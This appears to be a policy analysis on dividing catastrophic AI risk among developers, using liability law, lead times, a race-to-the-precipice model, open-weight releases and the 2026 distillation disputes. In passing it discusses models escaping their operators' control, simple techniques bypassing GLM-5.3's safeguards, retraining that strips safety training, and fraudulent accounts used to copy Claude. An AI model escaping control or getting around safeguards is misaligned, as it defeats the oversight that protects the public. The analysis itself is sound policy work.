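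A model that a developer uses only inside the company has no reach, but it should not be given a zero share of the risk, because it may be the most dangerous model the developer has. It could escape its operators' control before any customer had tried it, and outsiders know little about such models. There is still good reason to expect some risks to rise on release, because a company can supervise a few internal copies more closely than millions of copies working for customers, who will also put the model in situations that its developer never tested.

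### A million conversations or one power grid

One could correct for these problems by weighting each use by what the model can affect. The risk from a use is then the chance that the model fails multiplied by the harm the failure could cause.

Suppose that a casual conversation has a one in a million chance of leading to serious harm to one person, and that an agent controlling a power grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of causing a blackout that seriously harms a million people. The agent would then harm 100 people a week on average, as many as 100 million conversations would. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, those conversations would harm as many people on average as twelve such agents.

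The difference is even larger if one measures the probability of a catastrophe instead of average harm. Under a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, separate conversations that each harm one person add nothing to that probability, so all of the risk comes from the agent.

These results depend heavily on the failure rate, which is a guess. If the agent could only propose changes and an engineer had to approve each one, the chance of a blackout might fall to 1 in 10 million. The average harm would then be a tenth of a person, less than the harm from the million conversations. So what owners allow their agents to do without approval matters more than how many agents a developer has sold.

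The electricity company decided to connect the agent to the grid, so the risk may not belong to the developer at all. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would assign liability to whoever is best able to supervise and direct the agent. Early in a technology's life this is often the developer, but as use spreads it is more likely to be the owner or operator. If several parties share control, Lior would hold each of them liable for the whole damage. A developer's access-weighted reach is therefore an upper limit on its share if its customers also count as parties to the risk.

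Weighting by access seems right in principle, but a developer may not have the necessary information about its customers, especially those who buy its models through a cloud company. A regulator could start with the few places where access matters most, by requiring electricity companies, water companies and hospitals to report which models can change their systems without human approval.

### Market-share liability

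American courts have used sales to divide responsibility for a harm. The precedent is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a malignant tumour and sued the makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. DES could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after at least ten or twelve years. By then Sindell could not find out which of about 200 companies, all using an identical formula, had made her mother's pills.

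A person who sues normally has to prove that the defendant's product caused the harm, and the trial court dismissed the case because Sindell could not. She relied on a 1948 case in which two hunters fired towards a man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court in that case held both hunters liable for the full damages. But both hunters had been sued, whereas Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 companies, so the one that made the pills might not have been among them.

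The judges solved this by using each company's share of sales as the probability that it had made the pills. Sindell had to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

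The rule works because it averages over many cases. Suppose that 1,000 women each win $1 million and that one company had 20 percent of sales. The company pays each woman $200,000, or $200 million in all. Its pills probably caused about 200 of the injuries, so $200 million is roughly the damage it did, even though nobody knows which women it harmed.

Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it most likely played no part in the plaintiff's injury. In the example, that is true of the company with 20 percent of sales in each of the 1,000 cases. The errors cancel out over many injuries, but they would not after a single AI catastrophe, because one company may have caused all of the harm. The objection is weaker when the purpose is to divide a risk in advance, because each company's share is then only a probability.

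### Whether AI models are alike enough

Lior argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some of the harm may appear only years later. Lior also mentions a moral argument for the rule: companies that learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards are all partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market.

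The California court gave that last argument less weight. Sindell had also claimed that the drug companies acted together because they relied on one another's tests and sales methods. The court replied that imitation is common in industry and does not make every company liable for its competitors' products. It relied instead on the fact that the products were the same. In *Write This Down*, which proposes a model law on market-share liability, Page also stresses that all DES was chemically identical.

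Courts have since applied the rule to very few products. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) explains that courts require the products to be perfectly interchangeable, but most products differ between manufacturers, including in how risky they are. The requirement is reasonable because, without it, a company with 10 percent of sales whose pills were ten times as dangerous as everyone else's would pay for 10 percent of the injuries despite causing about 53 percent.

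AI models can differ by more than that. In the earlier example, four companies have filters that stop 99, 98, 95 and 50 of every 100 dangerous attempts. If their models were used equally, dividing liability by market share would assign each company a quarter. Yet if each receives 100 attempts, 58 get through in total, and 50 of those, or 86 percent, are at the company with the worst filters. The three more careful companies would therefore pay for most of the harm, and companies would have much less incentive to build better filters.

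The models are more alike in flaws that come from methods the whole industry uses. If all chatbots tend to encourage the same delusions because their developers train them in the same way, dividing the resulting harm among developers according to use would be fairly accurate. Rostron proposes proportional shares for products that are not identical, which would extend the rule to models with different levels of risk. Each developer's use would be multiplied by its harm per use, as in the formula above. But courts would then need to estimate harm per use, and if they could do that reliably, they would have little need for a proxy.

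Courts may also need market-share liability less often in cases against AI companies than in cases against drug companies. The makers of DES kept no records of the people who took their pills. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of requests, which might identify the model involved or clear the company. Lior expects market-share liability to encourage such record-keeping.

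Even if AI models were interchangeable, a court would have to define the market. The California court counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages, the use that had harmed Sindell. An AI case would need a similar limit, such as conversations with teenagers or code written for hospitals, but the published figures are far less specific. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to divide damages by their third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would pay 63 percent, whereas dividing them by the number of American prompts in June would reduce its share to at most 29 percent.

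## Leading the field or following closely

Market shares don't show who reached a dangerous capability first. Suppose one company builds the first model that can break into well-defended networks, and a second company matches it four months later. The first company seems responsible for more of the risk, because such a model would otherwise have arrived four months later. But the second company would have built one anyway, and its safeguards may be weaker.

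### The gaps in late 2026

Most published measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each major open-weight release to the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

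Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public questions. The problems an attacker needs to solve are not on any public test, so the longer gap may be the better guide to danger.

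The leading closed developers are closer together, and their order changes quickly. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon near the top at 166 points. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That put Anthropic eight points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, a lead equal to the average gap between open and closed models.

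These comparisons all cover released models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic has at least one unreleased model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company will keep it for internal use but is not slowing development broadly. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi calculates that Model 2 is only about a month ahead on a general index. But it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest earlier models. A developer's lead can therefore be larger in the ability that matters most for self-improving AI than in general ability.

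### What a three-month lead adds

An example shows when the order of arrival matters. Suppose a new capability carries a 2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe until defences against it are ready. Without the leader, the capability would arrive on January 1, 2028. The leader brings it three months earlier, on October 1, 2027.

If the defences will be ready on January 1, 2029 whatever happens, for instance because power companies have already scheduled the replacement of old equipment, the leader lengthens the dangerous period from 12 months to 15. This raises the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

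Now suppose instead that nobody can start on the defences until the capability exists, and that they then take a year. They will also be ready three months earlier, the dangerous period is still 12 months, and the leader adds nothing. The danger only comes sooner. In general:

added risk = yearly risk × (years by which attackers get the capability sooner − years by which defences are ready sooner)

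The result can be negative. If the leader gives only defenders access for the first three months, attackers still wait until January 2028, but the defences are ready in October.

| Case | Months of danger | Total risk (%) | Added by the leader (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 12 | 2.0 | |
| Defences ready on a fixed date | 15 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Defences ready one month sooner | 14 | 2.33 | +0.33 |
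| Defences ready a year after the capability | 12 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Only defenders get early access | 9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

To divide the whole risk in this example, suppose that developers A, B and C reach the capability in October, January and April, that the defences are ready on a fixed date, and that a second or third dangerous model doesn't raise the yearly risk. Removing A would shorten the period of danger by three months, so A's last-in contribution is 0.5 points. Removing only B or only C would not change the risk.

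Shapley shares divide the risk from each stretch of time equally among the developers who had the capability by then. A alone bears the first three months, A and B share the next three, and all three developers share the last nine. That gives A 1.25 points, B 0.75 and C 0.5, or 50, 30 and 20 percent of the total. Economists use the same method to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths of it.

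If the defences instead take a year once the capability exists, the dangerous period lasts 12 months whichever developers are present. Each developer's Shapley share is a third, so being first makes no difference. The leader therefore has a larger share of the risk only to the extent that defences fail to keep pace with the leader.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

A case from 2026 resembles the last row of the table. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave selected defenders access to the model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai,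 also had strong cyber capabilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its own caution look useful and a competitor look careless. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.3 highly capable at cyberattacks.

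The five months helped defenders only where they finished the repairs. An unfinished repair can help an attacker. In a test by Epoch AI's researchers, described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders with early access therefore need time to distribute fixes as well as find flaws. The number of vulnerabilities found overstates how much earlier the defences were in place, and nobody has published an estimate of how many months earlier that was.

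### How a leader speeds up its rivals

The calculation so far assumes that followers would arrive on the same date without the leader. Anthropic doubts that this is true of its own rivals. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on "acceleration dynamics", the ways the company may help others build powerful models sooner. Competitors may train on its models' outputs, obtain leaked secrets, or learn how to improve their own models by studying Claude. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its large reservations of computing power encourage suppliers to build more capacity.

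Anthropic's August report, in thezvi's summary, adds that other developers use Claude in their own AI research, against the terms of service, and that Anthropic's internal research spreads. thezvi suggests another cause, that companies push harder when they are behind, and believes this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

A developer may also help other companies just by proving that something is possible. A company that doesn't know whether a method can work has to divide its money among several. Once a rival has succeeded, the company can concentrate on the approach that the rival seems to have used, and investors have less reason to doubt that it will work.

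These effects could be larger than the risk from the leader's own model. Suppose the leader's safeguards keep the yearly risk from its model at 0.2 percent, while a follower's weaker safeguards allow 2 percent. During a three-month lead, the leader's model adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. If the leader's success also brings the follower's model forward by three months, and the defences still arrive on the same date, the follower's model adds another 0.5 points, ten times as much. The leader's last-in contribution includes those 0.5 points, even though they come from the follower's model.

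Anthropic accepts the principle, calling these effects "meaningful caveats" to its finding that the direct risks from its models are low. But it doesn't estimate how many months it has saved its rivals, and without that number nobody can calculate its contribution.

Anthropic also says it isn't obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study models advanced enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, to improve safety measures, and to pass laws. But Anthropic also mentions democracies' lead over authoritarian states, which speed might preserve. Very advanced AI might also be safer if it arrives while training methods still resemble today's, and before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could speed up even more.

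Two of the arguments for speed conflict with Anthropic's list of side effects. If Anthropic's progress spreads to competitors within months, some of it reaches Chinese developers, so it does less to preserve the democratic lead. And if Anthropic's chip orders enlarge the supply, they help create the plentiful hardware that it hopes to stay ahead of. The arguments for delay seem stronger if the extra time would go to safety work or legislation than if everyone would simply wait.

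### Why followers keep arriving

Followers would catch up to some extent even if they learned nothing from the leader, because better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to any given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two results of this. More developers can afford to reach that level (the access effect), and each developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

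The earlier example of a developer with an eighth of the leader's computing power illustrates the access effect. In three years, the smaller developer reaches the leader's present level and has every dangerous capability that the leader has now. The leader is still ahead, because by then it can do with the same chips what would take eight times as many today.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most computing power will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. They want those developers to test for new risks, share what they find, and take particular care over releases. They also urge governments to prepare before many others have the same capability. The leader therefore has a duty that followers cannot perform, which is to give the first warning.

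In this example the follower is three years behind, but the measured gaps range from two to ten months. Followers must therefore benefit from something besides cheaper computation, such as what they learn from the leader, or use more than an eighth of the leader's computing power.

The leader's continuing advantage protects people more from some dangers than from others. Defenders with the leader's newest model may be able to find and repair software flaws before attackers with an older model exploit them. The advantage protects people less from biological weapons, because distributing a vaccine to everyone takes time even with a better model.

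### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

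A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team. Call this lead d. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level just below s − d, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when s = d/e. If the leader were any more careful than that, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. So:

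leader's safety = d/e, up to a maximum of 1

probability of disaster = 1 − d/e, down to a minimum of 0

With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the probability of disaster is 90 percent. Increasing the lead to 0.4 lowers it to 60 percent. If enmity is also halved, the probability falls to 20 percent, because the second team is then less willing to risk disaster to stop the leader.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If e is 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average probability of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. If two teams don't know either team's capability, including their own, the probability drops from 67 percent to 50 percent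 because neither can discover that the race is close.

The model can also be used to assign shares of the risk. Suppose that e is 1 and that teams A, B and C have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. A's lead is 0.1, so the probability of disaster is 90 percent. Without B, A would lead by 0.4 and the probability would be 60 percent. Without A, B would lead C by 0.3 and the probability would be 70 percent.

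| Team | Capability | Last-in contribution (points) | Shapley share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | 0.9 | 20 | 32 |
| B, the close follower | 0.8 | 30 | 37 |
| C, the distant follower | 0.5 | 0 | 22 |

B never builds the AI, yet it has the largest share by both rules, because A has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead of B. (The Shapley shares add up to 91 only because of rounding.) In the timing example, by contrast, the leader had the largest share.

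The reversal depends on the model's assumptions. In it, a team without rivals chooses perfect safety, so all the risk comes from competition. In reality, a developer working alone could make a fatal mistake, and that would raise the leader's share. The model also has a single winner whose AI decides everything. That might fit a race to a self-improving system, but it doesn't fit misuse, where a second AI with poor safeguards adds danger after the first one exists.

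### What followers are responsible for

The race model supports the complaint that close followers leave the leader less time to be careful. A leader that is six months ahead can spend four months on testing and stay ahead. If it were only one month ahead, the same delay would put it three months behind. A follower that gives up its own safety work to close the gap therefore adds risk in two ways, by making its own system less safe and by putting pressure on the leader to hurry.

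The other complaint is weaker safeguards, and GLM-5.3 is the clearest example. Anthropic restricted access to its own model, so many would-be attackers could get the capability only when Z.ai released a model that had it. Z.ai could reply that another open-weight developer would soon have done the same. If that developer was two months behind, Z.ai's release brought the danger forward by two months, and the timing formula applies to Z.ai as it does to any leader. If the yearly risk is 2 percent and the date for defences is fixed, those two months add 0.33 percentage points.

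Which developer leads therefore depends on the type of risk. For loss of control, the leader is the first developer to reach a capability, since a system can escape before it is released. For misuse, the leader is the first developer to make a capable model available without effective safeguards, and that developer may be months behind the frontier. A ranking by general capability would count it as a follower for both risks.

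A leading developer still bears some responsibility for what happens after others catch up. Anthropic expected the abilities of Mythos Preview to spread to many other models, and a developer that foresees this has a reason to consider its followers' safeguards before it shows them what is possible. But the follower still decides whether to release a model that people can turn to criminal use with simple techniques. That decision is easier to judge than the leader's influence, because outsiders can test the model.

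### Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads

Anthropic has promised that if it has a clear lead, it will use that lead for safety. Its policy applies this promise to "highly capable" models, which either could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. To identify such an acceleration, Anthropic looks for two years of progress at the previous pace happening in one year, with automated research as a plausible cause.

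If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In terms of the race model, this is a promise to use the lead for safety, and it matters most when the lead is long. Anthropic could wait several months if a competitor were six months behind, but the promise would probably never apply if the gap were three weeks. The scores from autumn 2026 suggest that short leads are common among the top companies. The policy also doesn't define "soon" or "significant".

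Competitors can keep their best models private, as Anthropic does with Model 2. The resulting uncertainty discourages delay, as it also does with Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. Reliable information about rivals would help, but in the race model, a leader that learns its lead is tiny may become less careful.

Holding back Model 2 is a more limited form of restraint. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal tasks, judged it too dangerous to release, or wanted to avoid accelerating others. Keeping a model private makes it harder for competitors to copy and for criminals to misuse, but it does little to slow Anthropic's own progress if its researchers use the model to build the next one.

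### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

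In June, Anthropic's own research institute warned that AI development could eventually leave people unable to control the systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The institute also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause AI development.

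Anthropic defends continuing its work by arguing that if one company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Its February risk report adds that a company at the frontier can make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and can speak to governments with more authority. Anthropic writes that it would not preserve this position "at all costs". It also concludes that its work so far has passed a cost-benefit test for society, though thezvi points out that Anthropic can't be objective about this.

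The two sides agree that self-improving AI is dangerous but disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If OpenAI is one month behind and would continue at the same speed, stopping delays the danger by a month, which in the timing example lowers the risk by at most 0.17 points. If Anthropic's example, research and competitive pressure have put its rivals a year ahead of where they would otherwise be, stopping early enough could have lowered the risk by 2 points.

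Anthropic's admission that it accelerates others supports its critics, but it doesn't show how much a pause would help. Much of that acceleration has already happened, and Anthropic can't take back what its rivals have learned. A pause now would prevent only further acceleration, unless it also persuaded other companies or governments to slow down.

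## Released weights, copied models and published methods

Rivals can build a developer's work into their own systems. A developer may publish a model's weights, which anyone can then run and alter. Other companies may train their own models on the answers of the developer's model, with or without permission (distillation). The developer's researchers may also publish a method that the whole industry adopts. If the resulting system does harm, at least two organisations had a part in it, and anyone dividing up the risk has to decide how much to assign to the original developer.

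| | Open-weight release | Distillation | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the source choose it? | Yes | Only if it gave permission | Yes |
| Can the source reverse it? | No | It can close accounts, but it can't recover the answers | No |
| Can the source trace what follows? | Poorly, once copies spread | It can often trace the copying, but rarely the effect | Hardly at all |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that can't withdraw a model also can't reliably repair it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but a flaw in an open model persists in every altered copy whose owner doesn't install the fix. Researchers can hide marks in a model's weights to help them recognise models derived from it, but others can remove the marks with some effort.

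Distillation is less clear-cut, because a company that sells access to a model has chosen to show its answers to strangers, even if it forbids them to train competing models on those answers. Published research is the hardest to trace, because a company that keeps its training secret doesn't have to reveal whose methods it used.

### The test for open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test in the debate about open weights, which is whether an attacker could have done the same thing without the open model. Many earlier studies had shown that an open model could help with something dangerous, but had not tested this.

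The test has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, including who would attack and how, then estimates the risk that would exist without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst next examines the evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond what attackers can already do with closed models or a search engine. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could adapt and to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

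Kapoor and colleagues assessed marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same models, and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The first judgment is now out of date, as GLM-5.3's browser attacks show, but their test for marginal risk doesn't depend on it.

The baseline in this test is a world with no open models. This suits a legislature deciding whether to restrict open models as a class, and it prevents each of two similar models from being judged to add no risk because the other is available. A company deciding whether to release one model usually asks the narrower question of how much risk that model would add to a world that already has every other open model.

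### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues apply the marginal risk approach to individual releases. They wrote their framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework covers only open models that approach or match the frontier. It calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring if a release exceeds the best closed models. Under the framework, a release that equals them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the developer community.

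This seems a sensible way to direct limited attention, but distance from the closed frontier can be a poor measure of what attackers gain. For example, suppose the best closed model solves 90 of 100 tasks on a test of hacking skill, and the best open model solves 50. If a developer then publishes the weights of a model that solves 75, that model is 15 tasks behind the closed frontier. But if the closed model's safeguards work, many attackers can't use it for hacking, and the release takes them from 50 tasks to 75. For misuse, it is better to compare the new model with the best one that attackers can already use without safeguards.

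Scrutiny based on a model's distance from the frontier also weakens as the frontier advances. Once closed models solve every task, a model that solves 75 of them may be classed as far behind, although it can do as much damage as before unless defences have improved. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping fixed "red lines", outcomes so dangerous that a developer should suspend the release. They also ask developers to review whether small increases in risk have accumulated over successive releases.

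As another protection, the framework sets danger thresholds at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones. Developers should test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by retraining it, because research cited by Tse and colleagues shows that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Removing dangerous material from the training data appears to be a more lasting defence, but it is incomplete because a user can supply the missing information in a prompt.

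Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in the kind of stages that the framework recommends. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access came next, and Z.ai published the weights last. This gave defenders some time, but it didn't change who could eventually obtain the model. The framework leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes that risk worse. A developer's score under the framework would therefore mainly reflect misuse and accidents.

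### A releaser, a modifier and a misuser

The person who misuses an open model may not be the person who removed its safeguards. In the simplest case, a developer publishes a model that refuses dangerous requests. A skilled team retrains it to stop refusing and uploads the new version. Someone who lacks the skill to retrain the model then downloads that version and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

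The harm needs the developer, the modifier and the misuser, so each has a Shapley share of one third. If a second developer had released an equally good open model that the modifier could have used instead, the first developer's share would fall to one twelfth. The four parties could arrive in 24 orders, and the first developer makes the difference in only two of them, when the modifier and the misuser have already arrived and the second developer hasn't. The second developer would also have a share of one twelfth, and the modifier and the misuser would have five twelfths each.

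| Equally good open models | Each releaser (%) | All releasers together (%) | Modifier (%) | Misuser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The first releaser's last-in contribution falls even more, from the whole harm to zero. Its degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it, falls from 1 to 1/2.

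The case for lowering the first releaser's share is that it now has less influence over the outcome. If it had kept its model closed, the team would have retrained the other model. The modifier and the misuser could each still have prevented the harm alone, so it is reasonable for them to take a larger share.

A second open model can reduce the first releaser's share of the risk, even though the first releaser's conduct hasn't changed and the total risk may have risen. Suppose the risk is 0.30 percent a year with either model alone and 0.36 percent with both, because some attackers find the second one easier to use. The first releaser's Shapley share was 0.10 percentage points when its model was the only one. With both models available, each releaser's share is 0.04 points, or 0.08 together. The releasers' combined share has fallen by a fifth even though the total risk has risen by a fifth.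 If a regulator based a charge on these shares, the developers would pay less in total after the second release than the first developer paid before it.

One remedy is to treat the supply of an open model as a single role, give that role one third of the harm and divide that third among the releasers, so that two releasers would have a sixth each. Economists use a variant of the Shapley share, called the Owen value, for parties that belong to groups. With this method, the releasers' combined share would not fall as their number grew, but somebody would have to decide which models are similar enough to group together.

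A fair measure of a developer's share would depend on the substitutes that existed, or were clearly about to appear, on the day it released its model. A developer that publishes weights in March, when no comparable open model exists, can't justify the decision by pointing to one that a rival publishes in June, and it can't withdraw its own model when the rival's arrives. This approach would reduce the rival's share more than the first developer's, which seems right because only the rival decided with a substitute already available.

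Substitutes for the modifier can also raise a releaser's share. With one open model and three teams that could each strip its safeguards, the releaser and the misuser have 45 percent each and the three teams share the remaining 10 percent. So a developer can't assume that most of the responsibility passes to whoever modifies its model, because if many people are able and willing to modify it, the developer is harder to replace than they are. Tse and colleagues note that retraining the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the number of possible modifiers. But one modified copy is enough to supply everyone else.

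### Who answers for a modified model

Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. They report that under the European Union's code of practice, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that retrains an open model for hospitals might take on a provider's duties under this rule, but an anonymous person who removes the model's safeguards is unlikely to accept them.

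In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes dividing liability according to how specific each party's intention was and how far it could foresee the kind of harm that followed. Adequate warnings could move responsibility for an open model from its developer towards those who deploy and use it. This works well for a business that ignores a warning and offers children an unsuitable model. It is less convincing for terrorism, because a warning doesn't deter a terrorist, and the developer knows in advance that somebody will probably remove the safeguards. Hilbert's foreseeability test would then leave the developer partly responsible.

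Hilbert also discusses the American law on cleaning up toxic waste as a model for cases with many contributors. Each contributor is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. Under a similar rule for open models, whoever released the model would have to show how little it had mattered. That seems fairer than requiring victims to trace a chain of anonymous modifications, though the releaser may not be able to trace it either.

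### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation is a normal way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The disputes are about copying another company's model without permission. A developer can collect a rival model's answers, and can also use that model to invent training tasks or grade other answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs and train their own models on them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it linked the accounts to the developers through internet addresses, technical infrastructure and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly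 half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

None of the three developers accused by Anthropic had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account.

| When Anthropic made the claim | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
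|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | About 151 million, May to July |

The June figure comes from *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used 25,000 fake accounts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese industry research institute, who argued that distillation is widespread and that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors.

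ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, among the seven laboratories Anthropic accused in September. Z.ai is therefore an alleged copier as well as the releaser of GLM-5.3. The larger Alibaba figure also comes from ClawBeat's report. It covers a period that overlaps with that of the June claim, so adding the two figures could count the same exchanges twice.

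In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻, includes a reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot team member. Xia said that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and mocked the idea that Moonshot could have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days.

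Xia's reply strongly answers the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address copying from earlier Claude models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that its training had included data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5, according to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*. His conclusion fits Anthropic's February accusation better than the White House's July one. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers criticised the lack of evidence for the White House's claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

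China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations as baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). In September, after American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, the ministry repeated its position and called the technique neutral and common worldwide (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is common, but that doesn't settle whether a company had permission, because distilling an open model whose licence allows it is different from opening thousands of fake accounts to query a closed one.

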